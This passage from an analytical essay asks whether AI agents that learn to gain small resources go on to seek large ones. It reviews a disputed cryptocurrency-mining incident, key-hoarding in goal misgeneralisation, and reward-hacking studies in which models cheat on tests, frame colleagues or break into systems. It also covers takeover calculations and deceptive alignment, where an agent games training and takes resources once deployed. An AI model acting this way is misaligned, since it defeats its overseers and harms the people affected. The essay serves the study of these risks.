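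It is also unclear which model did the mining. *Let It Flow* attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, but describes it in a section on preparing training data, which ends by describing safe examples that the team made for *later* imitation training and reinforcement learning. Other models, including Claude and a large version of Qwen, had produced much of the recorded behaviour that ROME learned from. If one of those models did the mining, ROME's own reinforcement learning can't have caused it.

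Even if the original account is entirely accurate, it doesn't show that training rewarded the mining. ROME earned positive reward only for passing all the tests, so mining could have raised the reward only by making the agent more likely to pass, for example by paying for something the task needed. The account mentions no earnings or purchases, and the researchers say the mining wasn't necessary for the tasks.

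A successful episode that happened to include mining would have reinforced the mining too, but over many episodes these coincidences cancel out. Training favours mining only if mining makes an episode more likely to pass, and neither the paper nor the later statement compares pass rates with and without it.

The alerts could have recurred even if training never reinforced the behaviour. The developers used more than a million recorded attempts to train ROME. If a model that had read about mining tried it once in every 100,000 attempts, a million attempts would contain about ten cases, even with no reward for mining. Reinforcement would have made the rate rise as training went on, but the team reported that the alerts were intermittent, with no clear pattern in time.

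Even so, *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* still cited the original version in October 2026, presenting ROME's diversion of processors to mining as an established example of an agent exceeding its task. Errors of this kind are common in reports about AI agents. When Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident records against the most detailed sources they could find, they had to correct 76, and two more conflicted with their sources. One of those two involved a headline blaming an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

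Their method could settle part of the ROME case. Researchers could rebuild the security audit offline, along with a control in which the server had no unusual processor use to investigate, and run the same models on both. If simulated miners appeared only in the audit, the task would be the likely cause. To find out whether the mining was rewarded, they would also need the training records, to compare how often similar attempts passed with and without it.

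## Whether learning small gains leads to seeking large ones

Suppose training has taught the software agent to request an extra hour of computing time at the start of almost every task. The agent won't necessarily go on to seek a thousand hours, or the administrator's account, as someone who expects power-seeking might predict. The reward for acquiring more can disappear or turn negative long before the agent has that much, and getting a thousand hours may require abilities it didn't learn by requesting one.

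### Where the reward peaks

As in the earlier case, the agent writes a fresh draft each hour and keeps any that passes. Now each draft has a 50% chance of passing, each hour reduces the reward by 0.05, and the agent must ask for all its hours before it starts work.

| Hours requested | Chance of passing | Average reward after costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.65 |
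| 3 | 87.5% | 0.725 |
| 4 | 93.8% | 0.738 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 0.719 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.499 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 0 |

An agent that usually asks for one hour and occasionally for two earns 0.20 more when it asks for two, so training makes the larger request more common. Going from two hours to three adds only 0.075, and going from three to four adds about 0.013. A fifth hour reduces the payoff by 0.019. Training therefore moves the agent towards four hours and keeps it there, even though each added hour up to that point increased the payoff.

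If the hours were free, each one would still help. But the tenth would raise the chance of passing by only 0.1 percentage points, compared with 50 for the first, and the average policy-gradient update would shrink in the same proportion. Training would therefore barely encourage the agent to ask for a tenth hour, though it wouldn't discourage asking.

A much larger request may earn more than the best small one. If 100 hours would let the agent complete a second project worth 10 points, asking for 100 would earn it an average of 6 points, about eight times what it earns by asking for four. But every request from 5 to 99 hours earns less than a request for four, so an agent that changes its requests gradually never reaches 100. An incremental payoff at one scale can therefore lead an agent to an exploration barrier at the next.

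### Penalties and missing skills

Larger acquisitions are also more likely to be penalized. Suppose that taking over the administrator's account raises the agent's reward by 0.3 if nobody notices and lowers it by 1 if somebody does. The attempt raises the expected reward only if the chance of detection is below 23%. A clumsy attempt that people notice 60% of the time lowers the reward by 0.48 on average, so training makes such attempts rarer.

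Ngo and colleagues argue that punishing the power-seeking people notice could end up rewarding discreet power-seeking, because gaining power often leads to results that people reward. In the example, a quiet attempt that people notice only 5% of the time gains 0.235 on average. If the agent sometimes tries each method, it learns from the same penalty to avoid the clumsy one and use the quiet one.

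An agent that has learned to make small gains may also lack the skills to make large ones. To get one hour, it writes a polite message. To get a thousand, it might have to raise money, hide a large job from other users or win over a committee. The simpler functions in digital evolution were useful stepping stones because the complex one reused their instructions, but filling in a request form uses few of the skills needed for a break-in. This limit matters less for a language model, which may already know from text how to do all of these things.

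### Hoarding keys

The opposing argument is that the network learns some rule that does well on the training tasks, rather than the table above. That rule may have no upper limit.

For example, suppose the agent can ask for hours one at a time and see whether each draft passes. Its best rule is to keep asking until one does. It then uses two hours on average and more than ten in only about one episode in a thousand. If someone later gives it a task whose tests no program can pass, an agent following the same rule will keep asking for hours forever. Training rewarded only modest holdings, but the agent needs no new goal or skill to go beyond them.

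Ngo and colleagues think networks may favour rules with fewer restrictions because these can be simpler to represent. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. The human desire for social approval now extends to strangers across the world. An agent might similarly extend a habit of gathering resources from small gains to large ones.

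An experiment in a simple video game comes close to this case. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to move through mazes that contained keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for opening a chest, which used up one key, but earned nothing for collecting keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. They then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

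The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest the agent may have learned to pursue keys partly because they came more often than the reward.

This is evidence that a means can become something like an end, but it doesn't show what happens after returns level off, because they never levelled off in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, notes that such mazes barely distinguish an agent that values keys for themselves from one that values only chests. An agent that had met surplus keys in training might have learned to leave them. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games,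 the agent learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin always was, instead of to the coin. Moving the coin to a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

The agent also hoarded keys by doing more of what it had practised, which was walking to them and picking them up.

Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about language models from such examples, because these models are trained on text about nearly every area of human life. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and ignore the chests, GPT-4o replied that this would be inefficient, since the game rewards only opened chests. Thorstad expects errors of this kind to become fewer and smaller as systems are trained in more varied settings.

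But a model's account of what it would do is weak evidence of what it does. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026), a test of cheating by AI agents, describes a case in which Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its abilities. After seven of its designs failed, it found a colleague's submission. It wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy the work, but opened the file in its next action.

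### Does rewarded cheating spread?

The closest experiments with language models are about cheating, so they bear on resources only by analogy. They examine whether a model rewarded in training for minor misbehaviour goes on to misbehave more seriously. Denison and colleagues tested this in 2024 with a curriculum that ran from mild to serious gaming of rewards. According to Phan and colleagues' summary of this work, rewarding simpler forms of gaming can lead to *reward tampering*, in which a model interferes with the reward itself.

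The best-known later study is Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). Golechha, Black and Bloom describe its design in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Anthropic first told models about ways to cheat on coding tests, either in the prompt or through invented documents in their training text. It then trained them by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the cheats worked, such as ending the program before the tests could run. The models that learned to cheat also behaved badly in unrelated situations, for instance by cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging safety research.

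Golechha and colleagues at AISI repeated the experiment with four open models. When the prompt described the cheats, the models reliably learned to use them, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In the most relevant test, the model has a chance to gain more influence. It works as a trading assistant and learns that its firm will expand AI trading if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. It can then frame someone by inventing a violation.

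After learning to cheat on coding tests from a description in the prompt, a 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo framed a colleague in 27% of trials. A smaller Olmo that had learned about the cheats from documents did so in 65%. Both rates were statistically significantly higher than those of versions trained without the cheats. On most other tests the same models misbehaved in less than 10% of trials, and GPT-OSS-20B framed a colleague in only 4%. So learning to cheat sometimes led to a harmful bid for influence that training had never rewarded. The results don't show whether the models were seeking influence or had become more willing to do bad things generally.

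In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no wider misbehaviour in models that had learned to cheat. They trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, in many coding environments that allowed different kinds of cheating, which the models had to discover themselves. Both learned to cheat often and tried to cheat on new tasks more than before. But both showed about zero misalignment on Anthropic's tests, except on one test that Kimi K2.5 had also sometimes failed before training.

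Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models learned a set of tricks rather than a general drive for reward. In an unfamiliar environment, a model would often try the first exploit it thought of and then give up.

One of their new tasks did involve a resource. It tested whether the model would acquire more processors than it was supposed to have, to speed up a calculation. The model cheated more on this task as its training on the other tasks went on. But it also found cheats the researchers hadn't expected, mainly doing the long calculations in advance and reusing the answers during the timed run. This sped up the timed run without extra processors. An agent that has learned to raise its score by any available trick may have less use for resources than one that works honestly.

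How a model interprets its own behaviour can also affect how far that behaviour spreads. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. They combined ten measures of misbehaviour into one score. The models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36, well above those that didn't. But when the training prompt said that cheating "is considered aligned behavior in this case", models learned to cheat and still scored about the same as those that hadn't.

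The cheating and its reward were the same in both versions, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. By analogy, an agent that learns to get extra hours by borrowing a colleague's login might become more willing to steal them, while one that learns to get them through an approved form may not.

Jose and Stastny also used about 56,000 invented documents to try to give the model this approving view before it learned to cheat. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the models given no such documents. As with GPT-4o and the keys, the model's statements poorly predicted its behaviour.

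Rewarded misbehaviour sometimes stays mostly in the form that earned the reward. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) rewarded the open model gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Over 60 training steps, its rate of harmful answers to these requests rose from 8% to 82%. The rate rose somewhat for requests rewritten as code, but barely for requests written as stories or in plain language. The training also penalised harmful answers to plain requests, so the result doesn't show how far the behaviour would have spread without that penalty.

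In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained the model in coding environments that rewarded cheating. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on one set of new coding tasks that it could solve only by cheating, but rose only slightly on two other sets of tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) makes the stronger claim that cheating learned in a small test environment carried over robustly to unseen kinds of task.

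Khursheed and colleagues also tested whether firm rules would prevent any of this. They first taught some copies of the model a constitution whose rules included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. These copies took longer to learn to answer the disguised requests, reaching 60% after 60 steps, but had roughly caught up with the original model after 120. They also learned to cheat on coding tasks.

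The rules mainly changed how the models reasoned. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models with a constitution argued that their rules didn't apply, in one case because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers. If training rewards small breaches of a rule about resources, a model might likewise keep the rule but interpret it more and more narrowly. This could help it move from small acquisitions to larger ones, even if training never rewarded the larger ones.

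Agents have also shown signs of escalating from cheating to unauthorised access. Phan and colleagues describe two cases. In the first, from work by Qi and colleagues (2026), agents trained in deliberately vulnerable environments attacked other parties' systems in simulation to get higher rewards. In the second, OpenAI's agents compromised research infrastructure during a test with reduced safeguards, then broke into a separate company, Hugging Face. Reward gaming was a contributing factor in that incident. Neither case isolates the effect of practising on smaller acquisitions.

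Finished models seldom seek power when nothing prompts them to. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) had leading models act as system administrators and looked for five kinds of power-seeking, including resource acquisition. Their corrected estimates ranged from 0 to about 5% per model. The test detected every case when they explicitly told models to seek power, so it probably wasn't missing the behaviour. But nobody outside the developers knows how often these models earned reward for small acquisitions in training, so we can't infer from the low rates whether a habit of making small acquisitions grows into seeking large ones.

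### When seeking power is rational

A planning agent might seek a great deal of power without first learning to seek small gains. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith sets out the conditions for this. The agent must be able to make plans, act on them and see them through, and the plans it considers must include ways to gain power. It must also care about some outcome in the world, over a period long enough to gain the power and use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into more computers, even if they would help.

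Even then, the plan must be better than the alternatives by the agent's own standards. Carlsmith's earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, breaks this down into five factors:

- satisfaction, or how good the best alternative is
- ambition, or how much the agent values the power if it succeeds
- inhibition, or how much it dislikes what it must do along the way
- its estimated chance of success
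- its aversion to trying and failing

If we put everything on one scale and call the chance of success p, seeking power is rational when:

p × (value of success − inhibition) + (1 − p) × value of failure > value of the best alternative

Suppose success is worth 1 minus 0.1 for inhibition, failure is worth −1, and the best alternative is worth 0.7. The agent should try only if its chance of success is above 89%. If the alternative is worth nothing, perhaps because someone has blocked the approved route, a 53% chance is enough.

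Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI takeover skip most of this calculation because they assume an AI that could take over easily and in many ways. Failure then hardly matters, and the AI can probably find a route that its inhibitions don't rule out, so it needs only a slight preference for having the power. Tarsney's predictions are similarly strongest for agents close to absolute power. For a weaker agent, each factor can change whether takeover is worth attempting. Bostrom's agent might take over the world to recheck its paperclips if it had nothing to lose by doing so. Carlsmith points out that for an agent that wants a single paperclip, even a 1% chance of losing it in the attempt would make the plan much less appealing.

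A reader commenting on the earlier essay goes further and argues that even an easy takeover may not be worth it, because an AI could sell its services, save the money and buy what it wants without risking a war. Another reader replied that people could also lose control through lawful means, such as lobbying or persuasion. The reply seems right about resource acquisition, because the first reader's objection is about how an agent would gather resources and leaves open how much it would gather.

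Thorstad's objection does concern the size of the error in an AI's values. An AI that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea has a misaligned goal, but it wouldn't disempower humanity to make them drink more. To do that, it would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care about something else so much that it outweighed everything. Thorstad sees no good argument that training will produce errors that large.

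Carlsmith's best answer is that the required error shrinks as the AI's power grows. An agent needs only a small reason to take over if it can do so while losing and risking almost nothing, by means it doesn't object to. That answer depends on the agent having such power, and Carlsmith thinks it may well be possible to avoid building a single AI with that much power.

### Tasks that end

The rival view is that agents get their motives from training, and that training tasks seldom reward unlimited acquisition. Most tasks end within hours or days and require limited resources. Carlsmith accepts much of this, and says that many of the tasks people want AI to do seem too short to encourage large-scale acquisition, even by highly competent agents.

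A comparison with evolution strengthens the view. Evolution rewarded people only for leaving descendants, a very sparse reward, and they ended up with open-ended desires for wealth and status. Developers can score an AI's work at every stage and penalise methods they dislike, so they have far more opportunities to correct a growing tendency to seek resources. But frequent feedback can also make small acquisitions easier to learn.

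The best reply is that some useful tasks take a long time. Carlsmith cites helping a company grow over five years and managing someone's retirement savings, where gaining more money and influence could remain useful for a long time. An agent could also acquire a longer time horizon by accident, for example by learning a version of "avoid harm" that includes harm in the distant future.

If no training task offers more than ten hours of computing time, training neither rewards nor penalises the agent for taking a thousand. When the agent later gets the chance to take that much, its behaviour depends on which rule it learned, and many rules would have scored equally well in training.

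Developers could add tasks that offer far more than the agent needs, such as mazes with surplus keys, and reward it for leaving the rest. Ngo and colleagues' argument about *deceptive alignment* suggests that this may not always work. An agent that already had a long-term goal and recognised such a task as training might leave the surplus alone, because high reward would protect its goal from change and make people more likely to deploy the agent. It would then pass all of these tasks but still take surplus resources when they were real.
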